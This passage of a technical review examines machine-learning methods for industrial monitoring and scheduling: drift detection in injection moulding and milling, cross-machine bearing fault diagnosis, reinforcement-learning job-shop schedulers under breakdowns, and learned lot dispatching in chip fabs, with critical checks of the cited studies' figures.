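Plants have a good reason to let the reference move. In injection moulding, a machine presses molten plastic into a mould, and the result varies with the batch of material, the temperature and the wear of the machine. *Detection of concept drift for quality prediction and process control* (2023) compared nine drift detectors over 1,600 cycles in three experiments. The researchers deliberately disturbed a stable process, for example by adding moister material to imitate a change of batch, so they knew when each change began and that any earlier alarm was false. But a plant may want either to tolerate moister material or to stop it, and detecting the change does not settle which.

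*Automated process monitoring in injection molding via representation learning and setpoint regression* (Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2024) compares a moving reference with a fixed one. The model reduces each cycle's pressure curve to two numbers and flags the cycle if these are too far from those of ten reference cycles. When the reference was ten fixed cycles from the start of production, the system accepted only 36% of the good curves. When it was the latest ten cycles, the system accepted 87% and still flagged every anomaly.

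This is a large improvement, but it leaves many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 curves are abnormal, the improved system flags those 20 and about 128 normal ones. The labels came from limits that operators had set by hand on the pressure curves. The perfect detection rate therefore means that the system flagged every curve outside those limits, which may not include every defective part.

In the four datasets used to test anomaly detection, a cycle lasted 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, so ten cycles cover less than half a minute. A mould that wears out over months hardly changes in that time. The setting that removes most of the false alarms would therefore probably also hide the wear.

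### Keeping a fixed reference as well

One safeguard is to keep a frozen copy of the original model, or of its healthy reference data, next to the version that adapts. The milling case shows why the frozen copy cannot do the job alone, since after eighteen months it would flag nearly every good part. Together, the two can separate slow changes from sudden ones:

| Adapting model | Frozen model | Likely explanation |
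|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No important change |
| Alarm | Alarm | A sudden change |
| Normal | Alarm | A slow change, or an earlier one that the adapting model has absorbed |
| Alarm | Normal | A return to the original state, for example after a repair |

Neither model can determine whether the change is a fault, so engineers need the maintenance and production records. If the records show a new bearing or a different product on the day of the change, engineers can make a new frozen reference. Otherwise, somebody should inspect the machine before the model learns from the new data. Detecting sensor faults requires the separate instrument checks that chip plants use.

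Another safeguard is to train only on periods that someone has confirmed as healthy. In the pigment plant, workers already look at the mesh every two hours, so the training period could end with one of these inspections. Because dust can hide a tear, the plant could also treat the new model as provisional until the first laboratory sample comes back, and discard the model if the sample contains coarse particles.

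In *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things*, Sen, Nielsen and colleagues leave the decision to retrain to an engineer who watches for drift and falling performance. Their system uses experience replay, which reduced forgetting in three machining cases. However, replay does not stop the model from learning to accept a fault. If new recordings from a worn machine are labelled "normal", the model will learn that both the old and the worn state are normal.

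A product change requires a new reference for normal behaviour but not necessarily a new model. *Anlu* (2026) gives a pretrained anomaly detector an example of normal behaviour as a reference, along with the signal it judges. In training, the detector sees the same signal with two references and must give a different answer for each, so it can't succeed by ignoring the reference. A plant could then store one confirmed healthy recording per product and switch between them, although a recording from a worn machine would mislead this detector too.

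### Machines that the model has never seen

A new machine has no healthy recordings of its own at first, and usually no recorded faults for much longer. Ideally, a model could learn from other machines. For bearings, there is a physical reason to hope so. If the outer ring is damaged, each ball strikes the damage as it passes, at a frequency of

f = (n/2) × r × (1 − (d/D) cos φ)

Here n is the number of balls, r the shaft's revolutions per second, d the diameter of a ball, D the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres, and φ the contact angle. With 9 balls, 30 revolutions per second, d/D = 0.2 and φ = 0, the damage causes 108 impacts per second. With 13 balls and the other values unchanged, it would cause 156. The signature therefore differs between bearings, but a model given the geometry could account for that.

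In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a fault-diagnosis model on the language model LLaMA. The model takes a bearing's vibration signal, images of the signal's frequencies, and the bearing's geometry, speed and load, and distinguishes healthy bearings from those with any of four types of fault. Its accuracy was 99.4% when the training and test data both included recordings from the same ten public datasets.

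They then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other nine and tested on the missing one. The table gives five of the ten results.

| Dataset left out | Which fault? | Healthy or faulty? | Which fault, after five samples per fault and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| XJTU | 20% | 68% | 96% |
| HUST | 28% | 76% | 57% |
| PU | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| JNU | 48% | 66% | 99% |
| SQV | 63% | 86% | 99% |

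Accuracy in naming the fault was below 50% on nine of the ten datasets. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot yet reliably diagnose an unseen machine, but they see some robustness in the simpler task of telling healthy bearings from faulty ones, where accuracy ranged from 63% to 91%. Even this may be too generous, because calling every bearing faulty would have been right for about 71% of the samples in their pooled test set, and the model averaged 73% over the ten datasets. The comparison is rough because the share of faulty bearings differs between datasets, but it gives little reason to trust the model on a new machine.

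Five labelled samples per fault and condition, from up to three conditions, raised the accuracy to between 57% and 100%. To collect even these few samples, a plant would have to wait for every fault to occur on the new machine or damage bearings on purpose. The test used the remaining samples of the same dataset, so it probably included some of the same damaged bearings that the labelled samples came from.

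The model did better with unseen speeds and loads on known machines, where accuracy was above 80% in 17 of 26 tests. On the HUST data, accuracy was 88% at the lowest speed and 63% at the highest, but only 57% at one speed in between. The results therefore only partly support Zou and colleagues' conclusion that the model works well between the conditions it has learned and fails beyond them. A plant should test each speed it intends to use, even if the training data contain slower and faster ones.

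Nominally identical machines can also differ so much that a model trained on some of them fails on another. *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pre-trained Time-series Model* (Li, Sano and colleagues, 2026) trained anomaly detectors on two conveyor test machines and tested them on a third. With raw signals, the detectors flagged nearly everything as abnormal and had an F1 of about 0.18. The study then used MOMENT, another pretrained time-series model, to turn each recording into 1,024 features. It kept the 100 that best separated normal from abnormal operation, after checking that few of these also revealed which machine a recording came from. With these features, the best detector reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. However, choosing them required 2,000 abnormal recordings from the first two machines, and the study tested the detectors on only one new machine.

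If a plant can record some healthy operation, a small model fitted to that data may be a better choice than a large pretrained one. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, compared the foundation model MOMENT, without further training, with small models fitted to healthy data from the same kind of machine. One task was to recognise the last 30 cycles before failure in simulated aircraft engines that were new to both models. A 14-kilobyte autoencoder fitted to 512 healthy windows had a ROC-AUC of 0.96, against 0.73 for MOMENT, which took up 138 megabytes. On pump sounds, a classical method fitted to 160 normal recordings scored 0.69 and MOMENT 0.55.

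The comparison might look different if MOMENT had been trained further on the same healthy data. *Data-Efficient Motor Condition Monitoring with Time Series Foundation Models* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports 90% accuracy in diagnosing motors with Mantis, a third pretrained model, using only 1% of the training data. Pretraining therefore seems more useful for reducing the number of recordings needed from a new machine than for eliminating the need for them.

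## Job-shop schedulers under breakdowns and changed layouts

When a machine stops, somebody has to decide what the others should do. This is hard in a job shop, where each job needs a series of steps on particular machines and different jobs take different routes. A machine can work on only one job at a time, and a job must finish each step before starting the next. The usual aim is a short makespan, the time until the last job is finished. In a flexible job shop, several machines can do the same step, perhaps at different speeds.

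Suppose a shop has two machines, A and B, and three jobs:

- Job 1 needs A for 1 hour, then B for 6 hours.
- Job 2 needs A for 3 hours, then B for 1 hour, then A again for 1 hour.
- Job 3 needs A for 2 hours.

All three jobs start out waiting for A. The table gives the best schedule for each of two choices, with start and end times in hours.

| Situation | Machine A | Machine B | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|
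| Both work, job 1 first | Job 1 (0–1), job 2 (1–4), job 3 (4–6), job 2 (8–9) | Job 1 (1–7), job 2 (7–8) | 9 |
| Both work, job 2 first | Job 2 (0–3), job 1 (3–4), job 2 (4–5), job 3 (5–7) | Job 2 (3–4), job 1 (4–10) | 10 |
| B down until hour 3, job 1 first | Job 1 (0–1), job 2 (1–4), job 3 (4–6), job 2 (10–11) | Job 1 (3–9), job 2 (9–10) | 11 |
| B down until hour 3, job 2 first | Job 2 (0–3), job 1 (3–4), job 2 (4–5), job 3 (5–7) | Job 2 (3–4), job 1 (4–10) | 10 |

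Normally, A should process job 1 first because this gives B six hours of work early. If B is down for three hours, job 1 would only wait there, so the failure at B means A should start with job 2 instead. A dispatching rule that always takes the job with the shortest next step would pick job 1 in both situations. If the repair takes less than two hours, job 1 should still go first.

### How a policy learns to schedule

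A learned policy is trained on a simulated shop. Whenever a machine becomes free or a job arrives, the policy assigns a probability to each permitted decision, and the simulator carries out one. After many simulated schedules, training raises the probability of decisions that led to shorter makespans than expected and lowers the probability of the others.

Many schedulers receive feedback after every decision:

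reward = estimated makespan before the decision − estimated makespan after it

The estimate assumes that no remaining step waits for a machine. In the example, it starts at 7 hours, the total for job 1. The intermediate estimates cancel when the rewards are added up, leaving 7 − 9 = −2 for the best schedule and 7 − 10 = −3 for the other. Maximising the total reward therefore minimises the makespan.

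In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) penalized the policy only at the end, by an amount equal to the makespan. This worked better than rewarding machine use along the way, which can teach a policy to keep machines busy without finishing any sooner.

Their simulator draws the time of each breakdown from a Weibull distribution, which can make failures more likely as a machine ages. A broken machine accepts no new work, and a job already on it pauses until the repair. The software also sets the probability of impossible decisions to zero, which they call fault tolerance because the policy always picks a feasible one. But feasible decisions can still be bad. In the example, the policy can still start with job 1 on A when B is blocked.

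### Room for another machine

Some policies cannot accept a new machine. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (Tang, Zakwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for a six-machine shop. Its inputs are one number per machine (when it will next be free), three for each of 40 job slots and two for the shop as a whole. Unused job slots hold a placeholder, so the number of jobs can vary. The number of machines is fixed because every input connects to all 256 units of the network's first layer, and a seventh machine would need 256 weights that don't exist. Engineers could reserve spare slots for machines too, but if a slot was always empty in training, the network would have learned nothing from it about a working machine.

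A graph avoids this problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DredRL*, describe each remaining step, each machine and each pair of a step and a machine that can do it by its own list of numbers, such as processing times. The network passes information between neighbouring steps of a job, between machines that compete for the same steps, and between steps and machines. It then uses the same weights to give every permitted pair a score u, and turns the scores into probabilities:

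probability of pair i = exp(u_i) / Σ exp(u_j), summed over all permitted pairs j

For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a new machine adds a pair with a score of 1, they become 53%, 20% and 7%, and the new pair gets 20%. A new machine only adds terms to the sum in the softmax denominator, and a broken one removes terms.

The formula works even if the new score is meaningless, so a scheduler's ability to accept a layout is not evidence that it schedules that layout well. HGNN, an older graph-based scheduler, accepts problems of any size, but in Zhao and colleagues' tests with 20 jobs, 10 machines and widely varying processing times, its schedules were more than twice as long as those of a conventional solver.

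### Breakdowns against twelve dispatching rules

Lassoued and colleagues compared their policy with twelve dispatching rules on public benchmark problems with simulated breakdowns. They ran every method on the same 100 random sequences of events, so no method could benefit from easier breakdowns.

| Mean makespan with breakdowns | Average of the 12 rules | Best single rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
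| Small problems (up to 10 jobs, 5 machines) | 87.5 | 86.7 | 84.8 |
| Large problems (15–100 jobs, 15–20 machines) | 3,031 | 3,023 | 3,002 |

The study's headline gains of 3% and 1.1% are relative to the average rule. A plant would try to use a good rule, and the policy's gains over the best single rule are only 2.2% and 0.7%. Taking the job with the shortest next step gave a shorter makespan than the policy on problems with 50 jobs and 15 machines (3,575 against 3,627) and on the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines.

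In Lassoued and colleagues' results, the policy's gain over the average rule fell from 2.2% with 15 jobs and 15 machines to 0.4% on the largest problems, which contradicts their statement that the improvement was particularly notable on larger problems. They tested breakdowns combined with random job arrivals on only three problem sizes, each with four machines and at most nine jobs. The policy's average gain over the average rule in those tests was about 2%.

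### Unfamiliar sizes and random durations

Zhao and colleagues tested their scheduler on flexible job shops without breakdowns and compared it with OR-Tools, a conventional optimisation solver, which had up to 30 minutes per problem. A gap of 5% means the scheduler's makespan was 5% longer than the solver's, and a negative gap means it was shorter. The table uses the better of two ways to run the scheduler, either always taking the most probable decision or sampling many schedules and keeping the best.

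| Jobs × machines | Size used in training? | Gap, steps of 1–20 time units | Gap, steps of 1–99 time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 | Yes | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| 20 × 5 | Yes | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| 15 × 10 | Yes | 6.5% | 30.8% |
| 20 × 10 | Yes | −0.4% | 14.5% |
| 30 × 10 | No | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 40 × 10 | No | 3.3% | −5.5% |
| 100 × 10 | No | −2.8% | 5.2% |
| 200 × 5 | No | −2.7% | 0.7% |

The largest gap, 30.8%, is at a problem size used in training, so training on a size doesn't guarantee a small gap. The small gaps on the largest problems don't prove that the policy got better, because the solver is less likely to find a good schedule in 30 minutes as problems grow. Mistakes in the order of jobs may also matter less when every machine has a long queue and is rarely idle.

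The larger problems also add only jobs and keep the five or ten machines used in training, so they provide little evidence about a changed layout. The tests on four public collections are more relevant, because Zhao and colleagues used a policy trained only on problems with ten jobs and five machines, and the collections include shops with 4 to 15 machines. The gaps ranged from 0.5% in the collection where each step has the most machines to choose from to 7.6% in the one where it has the fewest.

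Gaps can be much larger when each step has only one possible machine. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a graph-based policy on job shops with five machines and tested it on two public collections with 15 or 20 machines. The second collection includes steps twice as long as any in training. Gaps here are measured against the best known schedules.

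| Method | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: job with the most work remaining first | 19.4% | 29.2% |
| Learned policy, one schedule | 15.2% | 25.7% |
| Learned policy, best of 100 schedules | 11.7% | 21.6% |
| Conventional solver, 30 minutes | 2.0% | 3.5% |

The policy could run with three to four times as many machines as it had trained on and beat the simple rule, but the solver did far better on average. The rule needs no training and also did badly, so some of the gap between the policy and the solver probably reflects how hard these problems are rather than the change of layout.

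Zhao and colleagues also tested random processing times, with a standard deviation of 10–50% of the planned time. Schedules sampled from their policy were 1.4–4.1% shorter than those of a solver that planned with fixed times. But when the policy always took the most probable decision, its schedules were 1.5–3.5% longer than the solver's on three of the four problem sizes. In a separate comparison on six sizes, replacing the diffusion model that gives the scheduler its name with an ordinary small network raised the average gap only from 23.36% to 23.56%. The researchers left breakdowns and new job arrivals to future work.

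### The job mix can decide which method wins

Tang and colleagues' policy doesn't assign jobs directly. It chooses between ten combinations of dispatching rules each time a job arrives or a step ends. They compared it with a solver that made a new plan at every arrival, with a limit of 60 seconds, and with whichever of the ten combinations turned out best for each test. These are the mean makespans for 20 jobs at the highest arrival rate:

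| Jobs and machines | Solver at each arrival | Learned policy | Best combination in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 307 | 338 | 378 |
| 85% short jobs, 15% long ones, one fast machine | 1,642 | 1,478 | 1,499 |

The solver outperformed the policy when jobs were uniform, but the policy's makespan was 10% shorter than the solver's when jobs were mixed. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the solver planning only for jobs that have already arrived, so it may fill the fast machine with short jobs just before a long one comes in. The policy had learned to account for future long jobs by training on thousands of simulated arrivals.

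That advantage depends on the job mix. The researchers trained and tested the policy on the same kind of shop, changing only the sequence and timing of arrivals. If the share of long jobs fell to 2%, a policy that had learned to keep the fast machine free for them might leave it idle unnecessarily. When jobs arrived rarely, the policy and the solver performed almost equally (1,753 against 1,757).

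### What utilisation says about a breakdown

Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling*, simulated a plant whose machines can change their set-up to do other kinds of work. Machines bid for jobs, and learned networks choose between the bids. They report that the failure of one machine cut the plant's capacity by 12.5% but lowered utilisation only from 60.0% to 59.9%, which they call remarkable resilience.

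Utilisation is the share of available machine time that machines spend working:

utilisation = total working time of all machines / (number of machines × length of the period)

Steady utilisation need not mean steady output. Suppose eight machines work 480 of their 800 available hours and make one part per hour.

| Situation | Working hours | Available hours | Utilisation | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
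| Normal | 480 | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| One machine down and left out of the calculation | 420 | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| One machine down but still counted, 60 hours of work on substitutes at half speed | 480 | 800 | 60% | 450 |

Output can also stay steady, because a plant that is 60% busy has spare capacity. If the other seven machines can do the lost machine's work at the same speed, they need to be busy only 69% of the time to make all 480 parts.

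In Sekar and Nezamoddini's results, utilisation multiplied by makespan is about 1,305 in every run that finished, with or without the breakdown. The utilisation figure must therefore still include the failed machine, and it gives no information beyond the makespan. The makespan rose by only 0.2%, from 2,176 to 2,180.

However, that makespan is hard to trust. In every finished run, it equals 2,045.61 plus the total set-up time, apart from rounding, so losing the machine added only about four time units, all of them set-up. In a real plant, set-ups on different machines would partly overlap, and the lost machine's work would have to fit around other jobs on the remaining machines.

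The figures also don't fit the plant that the study describes. The plant has five machines, so losing one would remove 20% of its capacity, not 12.5%. Its 50 jobs each have at most five steps of at most 15 time units, which makes at most 3,750 units of work. Over 2,046 time units, that would keep five machines busy no more than 37% of the time, but the reported utilisation without reconfiguration is 63.8%. Unless the steps took much longer than the listed times, either the breakdown test used a different plant or the figures are wrong. The 59.9% figure is therefore not good evidence of resilience.

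The study also found that, without reconfiguration, the plant could not finish its jobs after the breakdown, because only the failed machine could do some of the steps. This simpler result is more believable, since no scheduler can reassign work that no other machine can do.

### Learning from recorded schedules

Building an accurate simulator of a plant takes a lot of work, so van Remmerden and colleagues trained their policy on a fixed set of finished schedules instead. The policy can do better than any of these schedules by combining the good start of one with the good end of another. When it learned from random schedules for flexible job shops, its average gap was 10.7%, compared with 28.2% for the best schedules produced by random choices.

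Random schedules were even better training data than the much shorter schedules from a genetic algorithm, which gave a gap of 13.1%. This is probably because the random data was more varied, with 7.7 times as many distinct combinations of situation and decision as the data from dispatching rules. A real plant's records are probably less varied, because planners tend to follow the same few rules and can't schedule at random to collect data. But narrow records can still be useful, since training on the dispatching rules' schedules gave a gap of 12.3%.

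Incomplete records did more harm. When the researchers cut schedules short at random, with a 10% chance at each step, gaps rose from about 12% to between 27% and 39%. Plant operators who want to learn from their records should therefore check that these cover each job to completion, including jobs interrupted by a breakdown. Software generated all the schedules in the study, and the researchers leave real scheduling problems to future work.

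### Before a policy runs a plant

Engineers should first list the constraints that the model leaves out. Tang and colleagues ignore set-up and transport times, and van Remmerden and colleagues' policy receives no data on tools, operators or storage space. Without storage data, a policy may send five jobs to a machine that has waiting room for only two. A separate check can block such decisions, but the policy will still plan badly if it repeatedly hits limits that its inputs don't include.

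The policy then needs to be tested for the plant where it will be used, because benchmark results vary widely with the jobs and machines. Engineers can replay past orders and breakdowns in a simulation of that plant, and compare the policy with the best dispatching rule they can find and a solver that reschedules after each event. After that, the policy can suggest schedules for a few weeks while planners keep control. The next section covers a test on a real factory's data.

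The plant also needs a fallback that always gives a feasible schedule, in case the policy fails or the layout includes a machine it was not trained on. A dispatching rule limited to permitted decisions is usually enough, and it may reduce schedule quality only slightly, since the best single rule performed nearly as well as the policy in Lassoued and colleagues' tests. If no working machine can do a step, the fallback should hold the job and alert a planner.

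Finally, the plant should monitor the job mix. If 15% of training jobs were long, about 30 of the next 200 should be long, with chance variation typically around 5 in either direction, so 50 would be a clear change. The plant can also simulate next week's orders with both the policy and the fallback rule, and use whichever finishes sooner.

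## Dispatching in Infineon's chip factories when the load changes

A chip factory, or fab, can have more than 1,000 machines, while the largest job shops in the tests above had 20. A fab's wafers travel in carriers called lots, which are the jobs to be scheduled. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned policy could dispatch lots better than a real fab's existing rules, and whether it would still do so when the load (the number of lots of each product in the fab) changed. The German chip maker Infineon led the study, which took place entirely in simulation.

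### Why chip factories are hard to schedule

Each lot of wafers goes through hundreds of steps and returns to the same kinds of machine many times, so the queue at a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns, contains lots at very different stages. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that even the most urgent lots of one product took about 34 days to get through a simulated fab. Each choice of which lot to process next therefore affects other queues for weeks.

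Some machines process several lots at once. Suppose a furnace holds three lots, a run takes 4 hours, and only one lot is waiting. If two more will arrive in an hour, it is better to wait, because all three will finish at hour 5. Starting immediately would finish one at hour 4 and the others at hour 8. But if a breakdown delays the two lots until hour 3, waiting would finish all three at hour 7, and starting immediately would give a slightly earlier average finish.

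Many products are also allowed only on certain machines, which makes a fab sensitive to its production mix. Suppose ten lithography machines are busy 80% of the time, and one product makes up 10% of their work but can run on only two of them. That product needs the equivalent of 0.8 machines running full time. If its share rises to 30%, it needs 2.4 machines but still has only two, so a queue builds up even though the total work has not changed.

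Fabs mostly use dispatching rules because a solver, which could in principle plan all of this, would be too slow. Stöckermann and colleagues point out that even if it finished within a few hours, breakdowns and varying processing times would make its plan out of date within minutes. A trained policy is also fast enough, since it only has to score the lots waiting at one machine.

### Two public models and a real factory

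Researchers at Intel and Arizona State University developed Minifab, one of the first widely used test models. Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues later published SMT2020, a much larger set of models that includes one fab making a few products in large volumes and another making many products in small volumes. Stöckermann and colleagues ran Minifab, SMT2020 and a model of the real factory in the same commercial simulator.

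| | Minifab | SMT2020 | Real factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5 | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Products | 3 | Up to 10 | More than ten times as many as SMT2020 |
| Machines in a group | Speeds differ by product | Interchangeable | Often only some can do a given step, at different speeds |
| Rules to beat | One simple rule | Priorities, then one simple rule | Combinations that experts tuned for each group |

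SMT2020 matches the real factory in size, but its interchangeable machines make scheduling much easier. The real factory also restricts which products can share a batch, and its load varies in volume and mix.

### How the two training methods work

Both methods train a neural network that gives every waiting lot a score. The network's inputs include the time left until the lot's due date, how long the lot has waited, its expected processing time and how many other machines could take it. The network can compare lots in a queue of any length. Because none of the inputs identifies the product, it can also score a lot whose product was not in the training data, though the score may not be good.

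Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method. Like the job-shop policies, it learns from individual decisions, making those that turned out better than expected more probable. Every simulated hour, the software calculates a reward from the previous 24 hours. The reward rises with the number of finished wafers and falls with tardiness (how late lots are). All decisions made in the same hour get the same reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current state of the fab.

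To avoid large changes based on one lucky day, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

Here A is how much better than expected a decision turned out, and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With an ε of 0.2, raising the probability of a good decision from 10% brings no further gain past 12%.

The alternative is an evolution strategy, which ignores individual decisions and compares complete sets of network parameters. The study used a version called CMA-ES:

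1. Draw many sets of parameters at random around a central set.
2. Simulate several weeks of production with each set, in parallel.
3. Give each simulation a single cost, based on its tardiness and the number of wafers it finished.
4. Average the best few sets to get the new centre.
5. Adjust the spread of the next draws to match the directions in which the best sets lay, and repeat.

With a single parameter, the draws might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, with costs of 1.05, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.96. If the method keeps the two draws with the lowest costs, 0.9 and 1.4, the new centre is their mean, 1.15.

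For the real factory, the cost was

cost = (tardiness / tardiness under the existing rules) × (wafers under the existing rules / wafers)²

A policy that cut tardiness by 4% but finished 2% fewer wafers would have a cost of almost exactly 1, the same cost as the existing rules. On the public models, the researchers used a harsher formula that multiplied the cost by at least ten if throughput fell at all. This formula did not work well for the real factory, probably because throughput is much harder to maintain there.

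### Why delayed effects favour the evolution strategy

PPO achieved significant improvements only on Minifab, where the load is constant and lots finish within days. It learned from stretches of one to two days, which contain 16 decisions in Minifab but over 3,000 in SMT2020. In the large models, lots chosen today may finish weeks later, after tens of thousands of other decisions have also affected the result. The critic is supposed to account for these delayed results by estimating the value of the fab's current state, but the researchers suspect that its estimates were too inaccurate.

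The evolution strategy favors parameters that lead to less tardiness over the simulated weeks, without having to identify which decisions helped. Weeks of simulated production yield only a single number, so learning is slow, and training on large models takes days instead of hours. The method also works poorly with many parameters, so the researchers kept the network small.

The comparison was not entirely fair to PPO. On Minifab, training was much more stable when PPO learned from complete simulations, but the data from such simulations of the larger fabs did not fit into memory. The results are therefore evidence only against PPO trained on short stretches of data. A later study at STMicroelectronics got better results with PPO.

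### New loads and new breakdowns

The simulator draws breakdowns at random, so a different random seed gives a different sequence of failures. Stöckermann and co-workers tested their policies on new seeds, longer periods and different loads:

| Model and method | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minifab, evolution strategy | One seed | New seeds | Gains shrank but persisted if the policy controlled enough machines |
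| Minifab, PPO | Many seeds | New seeds | Gains held up well but were smaller than the evolution strategy's |
| SMT2020, evolution strategy | 50 days | Six months of the same scenario | Gains shrank but persisted if the policy controlled all machines |
| Real factory, evolution strategy | Two loads, two seeds each | The training loads and unseen loads | Gains shrank, and at least one load did slightly worse than under the existing rules on each measure |

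The real factory provides the most relevant test. The policy controlled only the lithography and wet-processing areas, and it improved results more under one of its two training loads than under the other. The results for each load appear only in a plot, with no average, so "up to 4%" is the best case. The SMT2020 test is weaker evidence because its six months may include the 50 training days and involve no separate product mix.

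According to the abstract, a diverse training set improves generalisation, but the evidence is thin. PPO did much worse on Minifab when it trained on one seed instead of many. The evolution strategy showed the opposite pattern. With more seeds, the gap between training and test results shrank, mainly because the training results became much worse. The researchers expect more loads and seeds to help in the real factory, but they didn't compare training sets of different sizes there.

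In an earlier conference paper, *Dispatching in Real Front-End Fabs with Industrial Grade Discrete-Event Simulations*, Stöckermann (2023) took each load from a different period in the previous two years of a real fab. The loads differed in product mix, number of lots and number of free machines. The policy was trained on two of them to reduce the flow factor, which is a lot's total time in the fab divided by its pure processing time.

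| Change relative to the reference | Load 1 (training) | Load 2 (training) | Load 3 (unseen) | Load 4 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow factor | −2.7% | −0.9% | −5.0% | −0.6% |
| Tardiness | −36.9% | −22.8% | −26.9% | −17.9% |
| Completed wafers | +0.35% | +0.79% | +0.66% | +0.13% |

Both the largest and the smallest reduction in flow factor came from unseen loads, so the particular load mattered more than whether the policy had trained on it. Stöckermann also writes that training on two sufficiently different loads gave a much more stable policy than training on one load with several seeds. This is the most direct support for varied training, but the paper gives no figures for the comparison. Two unseen loads are too few to estimate how often a policy will fail, and in the later study the policy did worse than the rules on some loads.

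The 2025 study mentions the option of instead retraining the policy for each new load as part of a fab's regular planning. Such a policy might perform better on the expected load but be less robust if the forecast is wrong. Since training takes days, retraining would suit a change that planners can foresee, but not a sudden breakdown.

### What the gains are measured against

On both public models, the evolution strategy cut tardiness by double-digit percentages and raised throughput by single-digit percentages. On the real factory, it cut tardiness by at most 4% and raised throughput by at most 1%. Even a 1% gain may be worthwhile, since a fab costs millions of dollars a week to run.

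How well the policy performs by comparison depends largely on the rules it is compared with. The table shows the results of five common rules on the public models, scaled so that the highest value in each column is 100. On SMT2020, the rules were used only to break ties between lots that were equal in priority and machine set-up.

| Rule: which lot goes first? | Minifab, wafers | Minifab, tardiness | SMT2020, wafers | SMT2020, tardiness |
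|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Least time to due date relative to time still needed (critical ratio) | 99.5 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 2.4 |
| Least processing time remaining | 100.0 | 61.5 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| Shortest next step | 98.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 100.0 |
| Earliest due date | 99.2 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 25.3 |

Choosing the lot with the least remaining processing time was the best rule on Minifab, but on SMT2020 it caused about 37 times as much tardiness as critical ratio. On SMT2020, switching from first in, first out to critical ratio cuts tardiness by a quarter without any learning. A percentage gain therefore means little unless the baseline is a good rule for that fab.

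The researchers used the best rule they found for each public model. But the real factory's experts had tuned combinations of rules for each group of machines, and the researchers call these combinations the hardest to beat. Presumably the experts had already achieved some of the gains that a policy could find on the public models.

The real factory is also more complex than the public models, and the policy controlled only its bottleneck areas, whereas in some tests on the public models it controlled every machine. Controlling more machines generally increased the gains. The study doesn't isolate these effects, so the gap between double-digit gains and 4% does not measure the value of expert tuning alone.

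It is also unclear why the 2023 paper found tardiness reductions of 18–37% on a real fab. The paper doesn't define tardiness or specify the rules used in its reference runs, so its percentages can't be compared with the later 4%.

### Event-driven learning at STMicroelectronics

Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), from the Politecnico di Milano and the chip maker STMicroelectronics, tried to account for delayed effects while still learning from individual decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the state of the fab at one decision with its state at the next. In a fab, the next decision usually concerns a different machine and may come only moments later, so the new state shows little of the first decision's effect. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* instead compares the fab's state when a machine starts processing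 a lot with its state when the machine finishes that lot.

They also learn from groups of decisions. When training in the simulator, they define the credit for a decision as

credit = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Q(s, a) is the estimated long-run value of choosing lot a in state s, V(s′) is the estimated value of the fab's state when the machine finishes that lot, and γ is 0.99. Training adjusts the estimates until the average credit over six hours matches the change in the fab's recent production and machine use. Those six hours often contain thousands of decisions, and nobody has to work out what each one contributed.

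An experiment on recorded simulator data suggests that most of the benefit comes from the start and finish times. With a standard method that follows the sequence of decisions, throughput was 3.4% lower than under first in, first out. When the software treated each start and finish as a separate example, throughput was 16.2% higher than under first in, first out, and learning from groups raised this to 18.0%. That 1.8-point gain is small compared with the confidence intervals of about ±5 points.

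The main results also use first in, first out as the baseline:

| Policy | Throughput relative to first in, first out |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −21.2% |
| Shortest next step first | +13.9% |
| PPO | +16.3% |
| Best learned policy (soft actor-critic, a method that rewards varied choices) | +20.7% |

A simple rule achieved about two thirds of the best policy's gain. The best policy's throughput was only about 6% higher than that rule's, and PPO's was about 2% higher. The study does not test rules tuned by experts for the fab, so its 20.7% gain can't be compared with Infineon's 1%.

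The shortest-step rule's success is suspicious because the rule finished 21% fewer wafers than first in, first out on SMT2020. Differences between the two fabs might explain the conflicting results, but so might the way the study measures production. Its training reward counts completed steps, called wafer moves, rather than finished wafers. A policy can increase this count by favouring short steps while lots that need long ones wait. With the best policy, one segment of the production process held 91% more lots than under first in, first out. Yeganeh and colleagues report neither tardiness nor the time lots spend in the fab, and they leave due dates to future work.

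### Did the study test a new product mix?

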